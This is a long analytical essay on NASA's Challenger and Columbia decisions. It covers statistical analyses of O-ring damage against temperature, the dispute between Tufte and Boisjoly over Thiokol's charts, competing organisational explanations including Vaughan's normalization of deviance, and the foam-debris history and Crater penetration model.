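Feynman found a much better system in the flight software, which had more than 250,000 lines of code. Programmers checked each new line, then each module, then the complete program. A separate group then tested the finished program the way a suspicious customer would. Any error this group found counted as a serious failure, even though no flight had been in danger, and people studied how the error had arisen. The group had found such errors only about six times. Feynman saw no sign that the standards were slipping, although managers had recently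 suggested cutting the tests to save money.

Software is easier to check in this way than a booster, because a test does not destroy the program. But the groups' definitions of failure did not depend on this difference. The software group counted any unexpected error against the program, while the engine and booster managers kept asking whether the latest unexpected damage had been survivable. The software group's strictness did not extend to all the electronics. Certain temperature sensors sometimes failed, and the shuttle was still flying with them 18 months after engineers noticed the problem.

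### What 24 successes were worth

Probabilities such as 1 in 100,000 need a precise meaning before anyone can test them. In 1988 a National Academies committee suggested imagining many thousands of shuttle missions and asking what fraction would end with the loss of the vehicle.

Suppose that this fraction is *p*, that it is the same for every flight, and that no flight's outcome affects another's. The chance of 24 flights in a row without a loss is then (1 − *p*)^24. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives

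*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117.

If the true risk had been higher than 11.7 percent per flight, or about one loss every eight or nine flights, the chance of 24 successes in a row would have been less than 1 in 20. Statisticians therefore call 11.7 percent the 95 percent upper bound. It is the highest risk reasonably consistent with the record of successes alone, and the true risk could have been far lower.

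By the same calculation, the number of flights needed to support a stronger claim is about three divided by the claimed risk, when that risk is small.

| Risk of loss per flight | Loss-free flights needed to put the 95% upper bound there | Chance of 24 loss-free flights if this is the true risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 25 | 74 | 38% |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 79% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 98% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | 99.98% |

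The last column shows why the successful flights could not settle the argument between managers and engineers. Twenty-four safe flights were almost certain if the managers were right, but they were also likely if the risk was 1 in 100. Even at 1 in 25, more than a third of programmes would have completed 24 flights without a loss.

Counting joints instead of flights gives no stronger result. The 24 flights included 144 field joints, none of which had failed catastrophically, so the upper bound on the risk of such a failure was about 2 percent per joint. But each flight had six joints, and six independent risks of 2 percent add up to nearly 12 percent again.

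Assuming that the flights were identical and independent is generous to NASA. Temperatures, leak-check pressures, putty and the number of previous uses of each case all varied. The bound therefore applies, at best, to a mixture of conditions like those already flown. *Challenger* launched with its joints 22°F colder than on any of those flights, so the 24 successes gave no upper bound on the probability of failure for that launch.

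The calculation also treats a flight with burned O-rings the same as a flight with clean ones. Feynman pointed out that this discards the most useful evidence. If the real risk were 1 in 100,000, engineers would expect to see only perfect flights. Problems and near failures should appear within a reasonable number of flights if the risk is much higher, and NASA had seen them.

### Four cold flights and nineteen warm ones

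NASA recovered the boosters from 23 of the 24 flights and lost those of the fourth flight at sea. *An Accident Rooted in History*, a chapter in the report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, lists a joint temperature for each flight. Four flights launched with their joints at 63°F or below, and all four had erosion, blow-by or heating at a field joint. Of the 19 flights at 66°F or above whose boosters were recovered, only three did. The Commission reported three out of 20 because it included the flight whose boosters sank.

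If temperature made no difference, the seven damaged flights would be a random selection from the 23. There are 8,855 ways to choose four flights from 23, and 35 ways to choose four from the seven damaged ones. The chance that the four coldest flights would all be damaged is therefore 35/8,855, or about 0.4 percent.

That figure overstates the evidence, because people drew the line between 63 and 66°F after seeing where the damage fell. With the line just above 70°F, six of the 14 cooler flights and one of the nine warmer ones had damage, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 12 percent of the time. The result also depends on what counts as damage. The flight at 63°F, 41-C, had only a trace of heat on one field-joint ring. If that trace is not counted as damage, three of the four coldest flights had damage, and the probability of a split at least that uneven by chance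 rises from 0.4 to 4 percent.

A different worry is that temperature was standing in for something else. All four cold flights came after technicians had raised the leak-check pressure on the field joints to 200 psi, which tended to leave holes in the putty. But the pattern survives if one looks only at the 15 flights with the higher pressure. The four coldest all had damage, against two of the other 11, and the chance of this is about 1 percent. (The Commission wrote that more than half of the flights at 200 psi had field-joint damage, but its table supports only six of 15.)

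The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that O-ring damage was "almost a certainty" below 65°F. All four earlier launches below that temperature had damage, but four launches are too few to support that conclusion. If the true rate of damage had been 47 percent, all four would still have had damage about one time in 20. The evidence that cold increased damage was good, but it did not show how large the increase was.

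### Fitting a curve to the damage

In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley published *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, which used a method that needs no dividing line. In the introduction, they asked what would have proved that it was unsafe to launch, and answered that any such proof had to be probabilistic. Cherry reprinted the introduction in *Challenger*, a teaching note from the University of Waterloo.

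Their method, logistic regression, estimates how the probability of an event changes with another quantity. A straight line would not work, because it would eventually give probabilities below 0 or above 1. The method instead uses the odds of damage, *p*/(1 − *p*), and assumes that their natural logarithm follows a straight line. For the damage counts in the 1989 paper, with *t* as the joint temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, the line is

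ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = 5.085 − 0.1156*t*.

Simonoff (1999) used logistic regression to relate temperature to the probability of damage in a field joint's primary O-ring. The data covered 138 rings, six from each of 23 flights, and nine of the rings had damage. In the fitted model, each one-degree rise in temperature multiplies the odds of damage by 0.89, so a ten-degree drop roughly triples them. If temperature had no effect, a slope at least this far from zero would occur about 1.4 percent of the time.

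The formula gives each ring a 3 percent chance of damage at 75°F, 26 percent at 53°F, and 82 percent at 31°F. At 31°F, it predicts damage to about five of *Challenger*'s six primary rings.

The estimate at 31°F is very uncertain. Including the uncertainty in both fitted numbers gives an approximate 95 percent interval from 16 to 99 percent. The data were thin even at 53°F, the edge of the tested range. A worked example in *Prediction*, a chapter of an online statistics text, estimates the chance of at least one O-ring incident on a flight at that temperature as 94 percent, with an interval from 35 to 99.8 percent.

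The result also depends on what counts as damage. The University of Toronto's *Analysis of the Challenger O-Ring Failure Data* compares the 82 percent estimate with a textbook's estimate of 99 percent, which was based on different damage counts for the same flights.

Intervals of this kind assume that the curve has the right shape. The 23 flights covered 28 degrees, from 53 to 81°F, and the prediction for *Challenger* extends the curve another 22 degrees below that range. The flight record could not show whether the log-odds stayed linear over those 22 degrees. Rubber might stiffen much faster below some temperature, which would make the estimate too low, or the damage might level off. The case for extending the curve to lower temperatures came from physics and bench tests, especially Thiokol's 1985 test of how slowly a cold ring springs back.

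### From a damaged ring to a lost shuttle

Seven flights had come home with damage at a field joint, so a damaged primary ring did not necessarily cause a disaster. Robert Dixon, an economist at the University of Melbourne, blurred this distinction in *The Challenger Space Shuttle Disaster*, a teaching paper about the same regression. He concluded that the probability of "seal failure" at *Challenger*'s temperature was close to 100 percent, but his data recorded damage. The managers deciding about the launch needed to know the chance that both rings in a joint would fail.

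Hoadley had already worked on a version of this problem as a member of the committee that wrote the National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988). The committee objected to NASA's new scheme for ranking hazards, which used words such as "unlikely" and "very unlikely". In one column of NASA's form "very unlikely" seemed to mean about one in a million, and in another it could mean about one in a hundred. The committee asked for numbers, with a written reason for each. As an example, an appendix, the National Academies' *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*, followed a single path to disaster through a field joint at 31°F:

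1. Gas erodes the primary ring. A logistic regression on temperature and leak-check pressure gave a probability of 0.95, with a 90 percent interval from 0.5 to 1.0.
2. Gas also blows past the eroded ring. This had happened to about 29 percent of eroded primary rings in the field and nozzle joints together.
3. The gas then erodes the secondary ring. This had happened in two of seven cases.
4. The eroded secondary ring fails. It had never happened in flight, so the committee left this probability as an unknown.
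5. The failure destroys the shuttle. The committee took this as practically certain.

The known steps multiply to 0.079, so each joint's probability of failure is 0.079 times the unknown probability in step 4. If a secondary ring had a one in four chance of failing once it began to erode, the risk of losing *Challenger* through any of its six field joints was about 11 percent. The committee's 90 percent interval for that case ran from 1 to 12 percent. If the secondary ring was certain to fail, the same formula gives 39 percent.

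The committee called the calculation only an illustration of a process, based on limited knowledge of the joint. Some of its steps are doubtful. For example, the two cases of secondary erosion came from very few flights and from joints of different designs. The regression also showed no significant effect of leak-check pressure on field-joint erosion, which the committee thought curious, since the Commission had blamed the pressure for making holes in the putty. But the appendix does show that the flight data provided some information about the primary ring in the cold and almost none about the backup ring, which the managers were relying on.

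Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley estimated a risk of similar magnitude in 1989. They put the probability of a catastrophic field-joint failure at 13 percent or more for a launch at 31°F, against about 2 percent if NASA had waited for 60°F. Most of the risk therefore came from the cold, but by their estimate a launch at 60°F would still have been around 2,000 times as dangerous as NASA's managers claimed.

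### Tufte's missing chart

The best-known criticism of the engineers came from Edward Tufte, a Yale professor who studies how people display data. In *Visual Explanations* (1997), he examined the 13 charts Thiokol faxed to NASA the night before the launch. He thought the engineers had the right theory about cold but failed to show the evidence for it.

The charts gave temperatures for only two of the 24 flights: 51-C, at 53°F, and 61-A, at 75°F. Both had blow-by, so temperature seemed not to matter. The charts left out flights without damage, which were needed to show that warm launches were usually clean. Six of the charts had no figures for either temperature or O-ring damage, and another six had figures for one but not the other. The charts were also hard to match up, because the same rocket might appear under a NASA number, a Thiokol number or a launch date.

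Tufte drew the chart that he thought the engineers should have sent. It plotted a damage score for each flight against temperature. The score combined erosion, heating and blow-by, weighted by severity, and was 11 for 51-C and 4 for 61-A. Dixon quotes Tufte as saying that with such a chart, "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger in such cold weather". The claim spread beyond statistics to software design, where AskTog's book *From Tog on Software Design* said that Tufte's slide would have saved the astronauts.

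Roger Boisjoly, who had argued against the launch, replied to Tufte with Robison, Hoeker and Young (2002). He had an obvious interest in the dispute, but he also knew what information the engineers had. The reply mainly argued that Thiokol's engineers could not have drawn Tufte's chart because they did not have the temperatures. In September 1985 Boisjoly had listed the information they needed to find the cause of the damage, including the air temperature at each launch. They received none of it, and the only O-ring temperatures they had for earlier flights were the two on the charts.

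This conflicts with Dixon, who wrote that all of the data were available to the decision-makers at the time. It also casts doubt on a claim in the introduction to the 1989 paper, as reprinted by Cherry, that a plot of the seven damaged flights against temperature played an important part in the teleconference, and that its U shape led people to see no temperature effect. If the charts gave temperatures for only two flights, as both Tufte and his critics accept, nobody could have plotted all seven from them. The participants did compare damaged flights and leave out the undamaged ones, but they probably compared only 51-C and 61-A.

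Robison and colleagues also argued that Tufte had measured the wrong thing. The engineers feared that a cold ring would not seal at all, and their evidence was blow-by, not erosion. Soot from blow-by covered arcs of 80 and 110 degrees in two joints on 51-C, but only 30 to 40 degrees on 61-A. A score that adds erosion and heating to blow-by hides this difference. The objection fairly describes what the engineers meant, but erosion was still relevant. In the National Academies' analysis, blow-by was common at field joints with an eroded primary ring and rare at the others.

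Their third objection was that Tufte had mixed air temperatures with O-ring temperatures. This would be a real fault but easy to fix, since the Commission later published joint temperatures for every flight. The four coldest flights on that list all had damage, so a corrected chart would support the same conclusion.

Tufte and his critics also disagreed about Thiokol's ground firings. Tufte dismissed four of them as barely better than nothing because the motors had never flown. Robison and colleagues answered that a motor strapped down on its side bounced and went out of round, which strained the joints more than a launch did. They conceded that the O-rings in these tests had held at 47 to 50°F, below the limit the engineers proposed. But because the putty in the test motors had been filled by hand, the tests could not show what would happen when a jet of gas reached a cold ring.

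According to the reply, the engineers argued that nobody should launch so far outside the conditions of earlier flights while the cause of the blow-by was unknown, and they never claimed to have shown a correlation. Boisjoly and his co-authors admitted that two flights were weak grounds for a general rule about temperature, but they thought the flights were enough for engineers whose normal practice was to avoid unusual risk, especially when a bench test supported the same conclusion.

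### What Thiokol and NASA could have known

Tufte asked more of the engineers than they could have done in the few hours they had that night. The most obvious shortcut was to use air temperatures at launch, which were presumably in NASA's records and which someone at Kennedy might have read out over the telephone. But Robison and colleagues give the air temperature at 51-C's launch as 64°F, while its joints were at 53°F because the shuttle had stood through days of cold weather. A chart based on air temperatures would have put 51-C, the flight with the worst blow-by, near the middle instead of at the cold end. To place it correctly, the engineers would have needed to calculate joint temperatures for every flight from the weather on the days before each launch.

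The two organisations had much less excuse over the preceding year. By the end of January 1985, NASA had recovered boosters from 14 flights. The three coldest flights all had damage at a field joint, compared with two of the other 11, a result that chance would produce less than 3 percent of the time. Thiokol was already telling Marshall that low temperature had made blow-by more likely. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that neither organisation did the analysis. They had twelve months to combine Thiokol's damage records with the weather data that Boisjoly later asked for, which NASA was better placed to supply.

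Such a table would have helped on 27 January by answering the objection that gas had also blown past the rings at 75°F. It would have shown the one damaged flight at that temperature alongside 16 undamaged flights at 66°F or above, making it harder for Lawrence Mulloy to say that the data were inconsistent.

A chart of damage against temperature might still not have stopped the launch. In his fax, Joseph Kilminster had already conceded that cold could impair the primary ring, and had relied instead on the erosion margin and the secondary ring. The chart would have strengthened a point he had partly accepted, but it would not have shown what the secondary ring would do at 29°F. Every flight on the chart had also returned safely.

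Only cold tests of a joint that opened as it did in flight could have supplied that information, and they would have been far better at revealing danger than at proving safety. One leak past both rings would have been reason enough not to launch. But even after ten firings at 29°F without a leak, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the next motor's chance of failure would have been 26 percent.

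## Rival explanations of the failed reviews, 1986 to 2026

NASA and Thiokol had years to test a cold joint that opened as it did in flight, but capable people at both organisations kept certifying the joint without that evidence. Participants and scholars disagree about whether to blame pressure to launch, weak engineering analysis, the limits of testing, or the way organisations get used to trouble.

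### Schedule and money

The Rogers Commission did not accuse any individual of knowingly risking the crew to launch on time, but its report has a whole chapter, "Pressures on the System", on the strain of the launch schedule. Many readers came away believing that managers had knowingly taken that risk. Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, described the version that the press turned into accepted history, in which budget cuts had forced NASA to run like a business and its managers, to keep to the schedule, had broken internal rules and ignored a warning.

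Allan McDonald, the Thiokol manager who refused to sign the launch recommendation, described the commercial pressure on the company in his memoir *Truth, Lies, and O-Rings* (2009). By McDonald's account, NASA was considering a second supplier and had delayed signing its next large contract with Thiokol, which together could have cost the company more than a billion dollars. Daniel Little's *O-rings and production pressure* (Understanding Society, 2019), which discusses the memoir, concluded that senior executives at Thiokol and NASA had put business and production ahead of safety. Little did not think this was hindsight, because Thiokol's engineers had held specific, well-supported concerns about the joint for at least a year.

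Thiokol's contract also rewarded speed. In *The Challenger Accident*, Dunar and Waring cite Vaughan's finding that fees for saving money and delivering on time could reach 14 percent of the contract's value, but the fee for safety only 1 percent. Thiokol faced a large penalty if a mission failed, but none for damaged O-rings. It paid for its redesign team itself. To get more money from NASA, it would have had to submit a formal change request, which meant admitting that its original design had failed.

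These incentives explain some decisions better than others. NASA announced the bidding rules for a second supplier on 26 December 1985, long after the readiness reviews had begun accepting erosion. As late as October 1985, Roger Boisjoly had complained that Thiokol's senior managers seemed to think the booster programme was "ours for sure". Fear of losing the contract may have affected the caucus on 27 January 1986, but it explains the decisions of 1984 poorly. The fee structure had been in place for longer, and it helps explain why the redesign was so slow.

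There is little evidence that anyone knowingly gambled. In a 1996 passage that Understanding Society quotes, written before McDonald's memoir, Vaughan noted that even NASA's most outspoken critics, including McDonald, Boisjoly and Richard Feynman, had not accused any manager of deliberately risking lives to meet the schedule. She also thought a deliberate gamble made little sense when an accident would be so disastrous. But managers who put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 would not have felt that they were gambling. Pressure to launch could have shaped their judgement without their consciously trading safety for time.

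### Vaughan's theory

Vaughan had expected to find misconduct. In 1983 she had published a theory that competition and scarce resources push organisations to break rules, that their structure gives people opportunities to do so, and that regulators fail to stop them. *Challenger* looked like a good example. In the thirteenth month of her research, she examined three of the most controversial violations the Commission had reported and found that NASA's rules allowed what the managers had done.

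She abandoned her hypothesis and reconstructed the decisions about the boosters from 1977 to 1985. Her sources included more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she concluded that the accident was a mistake by people who mostly followed the rules. Her explanation has three parts.

The best known is the *normalization of deviance*, a cycle that NASA and Thiokol repeated from launch to launch:

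1. After a flight, engineers found damage they had not expected and treated it as a sign of possible danger.
2. They analysed the damage and calculated how much of it the joint could tolerate.
3. Engineers and managers agreed that damage within that limit was an acceptable risk.
4. The shuttle flew again and returned safely, so the decision became a precedent for judging the next damaged ring.

The reviews of 1984 and 1985 fit this pattern closely, because the decision to accept erosion became a reason to accept the blow-by on flight 51-C. According to Vaughan, managers did not force these decisions on the engineers. The same engineers who opposed the last launch had prepared the analyses that justified the earlier ones.

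Vaughan explained in *System Effects* why the engineers did not see the damage as a growing threat. Some signals were mixed, because clean flights followed damaged ones and seemed to show that a fix had worked. Others were weak, because the circumstances, such as the record cold before 51-C, seemed unlikely to recur. Frequent damage became routine, and engineers took it as a sign that the joint was behaving as they had predicted.

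The term "normalization of deviance" is easy to misread. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, an article from around the fortieth anniversary, applies it to departures from "safety protocols". In Vaughan's account of the boosters, the deviance was in the joint's performance, which differed from what its designers expected. Because the people involved mostly followed their protocols, the protocols did not stop them from launching.

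The second part, the *culture of production*, explains why they kept accepting the damage. Engineers learn in training and at work to expect tight budgets, deadlines and orders from above, so compromises between cost, schedule and safety seemed normal to them. One booster manager told Vaughan that he had spent far more time on parachute problems than on the joints because a booster that sank was expensive, while eroded O-rings "didn't have serious economic consequences".

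This quotation could equally support the schedule-pressure account, since cost decided which problem got his attention. But he was describing ordinary management, not a gamble he tried to hide. NASA grounded the shuttle for defects it saw as clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine, but it would not stop flying for a long study of a problem the vehicle seemed to tolerate.

Vaughan called the third part *structural secrecy*. People throughout NASA knew that O-rings were eroding, but the organisation's structure hid how serious the erosion was. At the lowest level of the Flight Readiness Review, engineers could argue all day over thick packages of charts. By the top level, the material had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes, and the doubts and contradictory data were gone. Senior officials and safety staff depended on the project's own engineers for their analysis. NASA's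 internal safety staff could not run independent tests. Its outside safety panel inspected only occasionally and did not hear about problems that engineers considered minor.

### Did they follow the rules?

Vaughan supported her claim about the rules by correcting the Commission on several points. Feynman had been astonished to find the words "acceptable risk" in the booster charts. Vaughan found them in charts for other shuttle parts too, and traced them to a NASA document from before the first flight, *The Acceptable Risk Process*. It required engineers to decide whether the dangers that remained after every precaution were tolerable. The phrase therefore showed that the engineers had followed a procedure, but not that their reasons were good, and Feynman's main complaint was about those reasons.

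The Commission had also reported that Leon Ray, the Marshall engineer, called the joint's design unacceptable in 1977. Vaughan found that Ray had written that making *no change* to the design was unacceptable, and had listed ways to fix it. Her correction is fair for that memo, but according to *The Challenger Accident*, test results from 1978 led Ray and his manager, John Miller, to call the design "completely unacceptable".

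Vaughan thought the Commission had also misread Boisjoly's 1985 warning of a "catastrophe". NASA used the word as an official category for the effects of a failure, and more than 700 shuttle parts were in the same category as the boosters. But Boisjoly also called it a "jump ball" whether the joint would hold, and that was not an official term. In any case, Thiokol had kept the memo private.

Her case is weakest on the launch constraint that Lawrence Mulloy waived before each flight. She described a constraint as a way to ensure an extra review, not to stop a flight, and a waiver as a signed record that the review had happened. Marshall's written rule was stricter and required either a solution or good reason to think the problem would not recur on the next flight. Mulloy could argue that a stronger leak check would prevent another ring from failing to seal, but he later said the project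 had "accepted and indeed expected" erosion. Marshall also broke the rule requiring it to report constraints to Level II.

The sociologist Meiksins (1997), in *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision*, found most of Vaughan's book persuasive but doubted that following the rules proved good faith, because people can use proper procedures to cover a decision they know is wrong. He saw no clear evidence that anyone had done this, but thought her argument too often "tends to assume what needs to be proven".

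Meiksins also pointed out that Vaughan had limited access to what happened at Thiokol, where people may have been more worried than they appeared. The company's internal memos from 1985 support him, as does Robert Ebeling's wish to stop shipping motors. Yet in formal presentations to Thiokol and Marshall in mid-January 1986, the redesign team described long-term schedules and did not warn that the joint was too dangerous to fly. Meiksins suggested that rank may have mattered between the organisations as well as within them, since Thiokol raised its concerns about the cold only after NASA, its customer, asked.

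### Marshall's side of the story

Dunar and Waring, in their official history of Marshall, dispute the Commission's view that the accident resulted mainly from poor communication and management at Marshall. They argue in *The Challenger Accident* that the Commission and later writers dismissed the staff's account. The staff maintained that they had studied the joint carefully, concluded that it was not hazardous, worked to improve it and told their superiors, and that they had not warned of an accident because they did not expect one.

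There is good evidence for much of this. The propulsion division at NASA headquarters held monthly reviews of the joints, and in 1984 senior officials there accepted the case for flying with erosion. In July 1985 Marshall ordered 72 steel case segments with the capture feature that NASA later used in the redesigned joint. Its managers openly bought a repair while still flying the old design, which suggests they saw the joint as flawed but not dangerous. Two years after the accident, Mulloy said that if there had been a "fatal error", it was the engineering judgement that the damage on flight 51-B was acceptable.

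But the history also contains evidence for the Commission's view, since even people who sincerely believed the joint was safe were choosing what to pass on. Marshall apparently told Thiokol to delete a sentence from the conclusions of its August 1985 briefing to headquarters. The sentence said that low temperatures made the sealing problem worse. Cecil Houston, Marshall's resident manager at Kennedy, thought that rivalry between NASA's centres had made Mulloy and Stanley Reinartz reluctant to tell Arnold Aldrich, at Johnson, about the teleconference. Houston said that they had always reported such discussions before.

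Dunar and Waring trace Marshall's confidence partly to its reliance on Thiokol. Marshall's own specialists knew liquid-fuelled engines best, so its managers trusted the contractor's judgement on solid rockets over Ray's and Miller's. Ben Powers, who also worked on the motor at Marshall, recalled that the engineers were "turned down over and over" until they accepted that the design would not change.

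Yet on 27 January, when Thiokol's engineers advised against flying, Marshall's managers challenged them. George Hardy said he would not launch against Thiokol's advice, but deference to the contractor cannot fully explain why Marshall treated Thiokol's reassurances and warnings so differently. Confidence in the joint and a wish to keep flying could each explain the difference.

Dunar and Waring call the teleconference a classic case of groupthink, in which a group's cohesion keeps it from seriously examining the alternatives. Mulloy used the same word when he testified to a Senate committee. The term fits the silence at the end of the call better than the two hours of argument before it.

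### Downer on what tests leave out

The other accounts assume that people could have recognised the danger in time. In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, the sociologist Downer (2010) argued that even diligent engineers cannot always do so. His example was Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost an 18-foot strip of its fuselage in flight over Hawaii in April 1988, killing a flight attendant.

Boeing had divided the aircraft's skin into panels ten inches across, with straps between them to stop a tear from spreading. The design was supposed to withstand a crack of up to 40 inches. To test it, engineers drove two 15-inch blades into a pressurised section of fuselage, and the tear stayed small. They also pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage section 150,000 times, twice as many times as they expected in the aircraft's working life, without producing a major crack.

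But that section was new and properly glued, and the laboratory was dry. The Aloha aircraft was 19 years old, had badly bonded panels and flew in salty air. Salt water had seeped between the layers of metal and corroded them. Tiny cracks along a row of rivets then suddenly joined into a crack too long for the straps to stop.

No test can reproduce everything about the real world, so engineers have to use their existing theories to judge which features are relevant. Boeing's engineers believed fatigue depended mainly on the number of times a cabin was pressurised, so they tested for that. If such a theory leaves out something important, the test will probably leave it out too, and a good result will strengthen a false belief.

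Downer calls the result an *epistemic accident*, one caused by an assumption that people reasonably held until the accident proved it wrong. He expects such accidents to be more common in highly innovative systems. He also expects them to recur until engineers learn the cause, unlike accidents in which several trivial faults happen to combine. Downer places Vaughan among the scholars who look for warnings and ask why people missed them. He replies that before some accidents, nothing distinguishes a warning from the ordinary irregularities of a working machine.

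Engineers in the booster programme made many doubtful judgements about which evidence was relevant. They relied on ground firings with hand-packed putty, and on cold tests in which the joint gap did not widen. In 1985 Thiokol also built a computer model, ORING, which predicted that gas was unlikely to burn through a sealed primary ring. As Dunar and Waring point out, the model's data came from flights and tests that had not ended in disaster, so naturally it gave no proof of a hazard.

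However, Thiokol and NASA had much better warnings than Boeing did. In 1977, the joint bent the opposite way from what Thiokol had predicted. In February 1979, engineers at Parker Seal, which supplied the O-rings, told Ray that the joint demanded more of the rings than they were designed for, and suggested considering another type of seal. A year later, a review committee asked for some of the missing tests. The limits of testing help explain why good results reassured people, but they do not make the *Challenger* accident unavoidable.

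Downer accepts that many accidents, perhaps most, are avoidable, and that people could use his idea to escape blame. His later book, *Rational Accidents*, extends the argument to technologies such as nuclear reactors and deep-sea drilling platforms, where even rigorous assessments can contain errors that nobody can detect.

### The waiver of March 1983

The four accounts can be compared on one decision, the waiver that let the shuttle fly with a joint that officially had no dependable backup. Aldrich said the waiver was meant to let the sixth flight go ahead, which fits the schedule-pressure account. But if Michael Weeks, who signed it, was honest about how little the booster worried him, he was not knowingly taking a serious risk, though he may have been in a hurry.

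Vaughan's emphasis on rules fits too. NASA had a requirement, recorded an exception to it and obtained the signatures, although Glynn Lunney did not convene his board. The idea of gradual acceptance fits less well, because NASA formally accepted the joint's main weakness before repeated flights could make erosion familiar. Only one field joint had come back with erosion by the time of the waiver, which was a response to ground tests, not flight damage. But Vaughan's history begins in 1977, so she could count the surprises in early tests as the first rounds of the cycle.

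The waiver strongly supports Dunar and Waring's view that communication was not the main failure. Headquarters knew from the paperwork what a leak could do, but the paperwork lacked evidence that the backup would usually work.

Downer's argument explains the least here, because the engineers had already identified the uncertainty, and the 1980 committee had proposed a test that could have resolved it.

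### Four sets of remedies

If managers knowingly gambled, the obvious remedy is to punish or replace them. Vaughan reports that the managers responsible for the flawed decisions either were transferred by NASA or retired early. Her theory implies that this would achieve little, because their successors would face the same deadlines, budgets and routines. Meiksins agreed that blaming middle managers distracted from the political and organisational leaders who had set those conditions.

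If communication failed, NASA needed different review rules. Before the accident, engineers attended only the lower levels of the Flight Readiness Review. Afterward, NASA allowed them to take part in all of it, so an engineer who disagreed could speak directly to senior officials. This would have mattered on 27 January if the teleconference had been part of such a review, but less in 1984, when the engineers themselves recommended accepting erosion.

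Vaughan's theory implies that a project's reviewers should not share its assumptions or depend on its money, and should be able to run their own tests. NASA created a new safety office at headquarters, but each centre's safety staff still reported to the centre's director and relied on funds from the work they oversaw. Vaughan, who later worked for the board that investigated the loss of the shuttle *Columbia*, also held the White House and Congress responsible for giving NASA more to do than it could afford. Dunar and Waring's account also implies that outside reviewers would help, if they were good enough engineers to find the weaknesses in the analysis.

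Downer's argument is a reason for humility about what any test can show. He notes that airliner makers were slow to adopt composites because they would have lost the benefit of decades of experience with aluminium. For the shuttle, similar caution would have meant staying close to the conditions in which it had already flown, as Thiokol's engineers proposed when they asked for a minimum of 53°F. Downer also observes that an industry that settled every doubt before flying would never fly, so this caution would not have meant waiting for everyone to agree, but someone would still have had to decide how far beyond past experience was too far.

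## NASA's later readiness decisions, 2003 to 2026

For at least three later spacecraft, NASA had to decide how far it could safely go beyond past experience. In 2003 its managers judged that a piece of foam had not dangerously damaged the shuttle *Columbia*, and the crew died on the way home. In 2024 NASA launched two astronauts in Boeing's Starliner capsule with a known leak, then decided not to bring them back in it. In 2026 it sent four people around the Moon with a heat shield of the same design as one that had come back damaged.

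### How foam became a maintenance matter

*Columbia* lifted off on mission STS-107 on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later, insulating foam broke off the External Tank and struck the left wing. On 1 February, hot gas entered the wing during re-entry and the shuttle broke apart, killing all seven crew members.

The foam kept the tank's very cold propellants from boiling and stopped ice from forming on the outside. NASA's specifications did not allow the tank to shed dangerous debris, and they required the Orbiter's heat protection to survive only trivial impacts. Yet debris damaged more than 300 tiles on the first shuttle flight. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), foam loss was visible on 65 of the 79 missions with usable imagery.

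Some of the largest pieces of foam came from the bipod ramps, wedges shaped by hand where the Orbiter's forward struts met the tank. NASA recorded the first known loss from a ramp, in June 1983, as an "in-flight anomaly", which meant that someone had to solve the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. Managers closed the anomaly because technicians had repaired the Orbiter's tiles, although nobody had corrected the cause of the foam loss.

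In 1992, after another large loss of foam, an office at Johnson called the damage an "accepted flight risk", while Marshall's tank project said that it was not a safety issue. Managers came to blur the distinction between accepting a danger and denying that there was one. They increasingly treated foam as a "turnaround" issue, meaning that it affected how long technicians needed to prepare the Orbiter for its next flight.

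NASA had seen how dangerous debris could be. In December 1988, on the second flight after *Challenger*, material from a booster's nose cap left 707 marks on the shuttle *Atlantis* and knocked off a tile. A thick aluminium plate happened to lie under the missing tile, and the mission's commander thought the heat might have burned through without it.

In October 2002, a piece of foam about a foot long broke off a ramp on the shuttle's external tank and hit a booster. NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying the loss as an in-flight anomaly, as NASA had done for every earlier ramp foam loss it knew of. Managers instead asked the tank project to find the cause, and let the deadline for that work slip until after *Columbia*'s mission.

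At the next readiness review, the tank project argued that the shuttle could keep flying because foam had never caused dangerous damage in 112 flights and the chance of losing more foam was "no higher/no lower than previous flights". The Columbia Accident Investigation Board observed that this also meant another loss was as likely as before. Two of the project's other reasons were false, because they assumed that the ramp's design had not changed.

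NASA's headquarters safety office also estimated a 99 percent chance that the ramps would lose no foam. Its calculation left out three known losses and included the right-hand ramp, which nobody had ever seen shed foam. The Board counted seven losses from the left ramp, including *Columbia*'s, in 72 flights with good enough pictures to tell, or about one flight in ten.

Managers were also trying to launch a section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004. Headquarters distributed a screensaver that counted down to the date. The Board thought this deadline might have influenced how managers handled the foam, but NASA had been accepting foam loss long before the deadline was set.

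### Crater outside its test data

Engineers found the strike on film the day after launch. A group of NASA and contractor engineers, the Debris Assessment Team, had to estimate the damage. Boeing's analysts used Crater, an equation for the depth *p* to which a projectile would penetrate a heat-protection tile:

*p* = 0.0195 (*L*/*d*)^0.45 *d* ρ_P^0.27 (*V* − *V*\*)^(2/3) / (*S*_T^(1/4) ρ_T^(1/6))

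Here *L*, *d* and ρ_P are the projectile's length, diameter and density, and *V* is its speed at right angles to the surface. *V*\* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating, and *S*_T and ρ_T are the tile's strength and density. The constant 0.0195 came from experiments, so there was good reason to trust the equation only for impacts like those tested. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared these limits with the strike on *Columbia*.

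| Property of the foam | Range in which Crater was validated | *Columbia* analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | up to 3 cubic inches | 1,200 cubic inches |
| Diameter | 0.4 to 2 inches | 6 inches |
| Density | 1 to 3 pounds per cubic foot | 2.4 pounds per cubic foot |
| Speed | up to 810 feet per second | about 700 feet per second |

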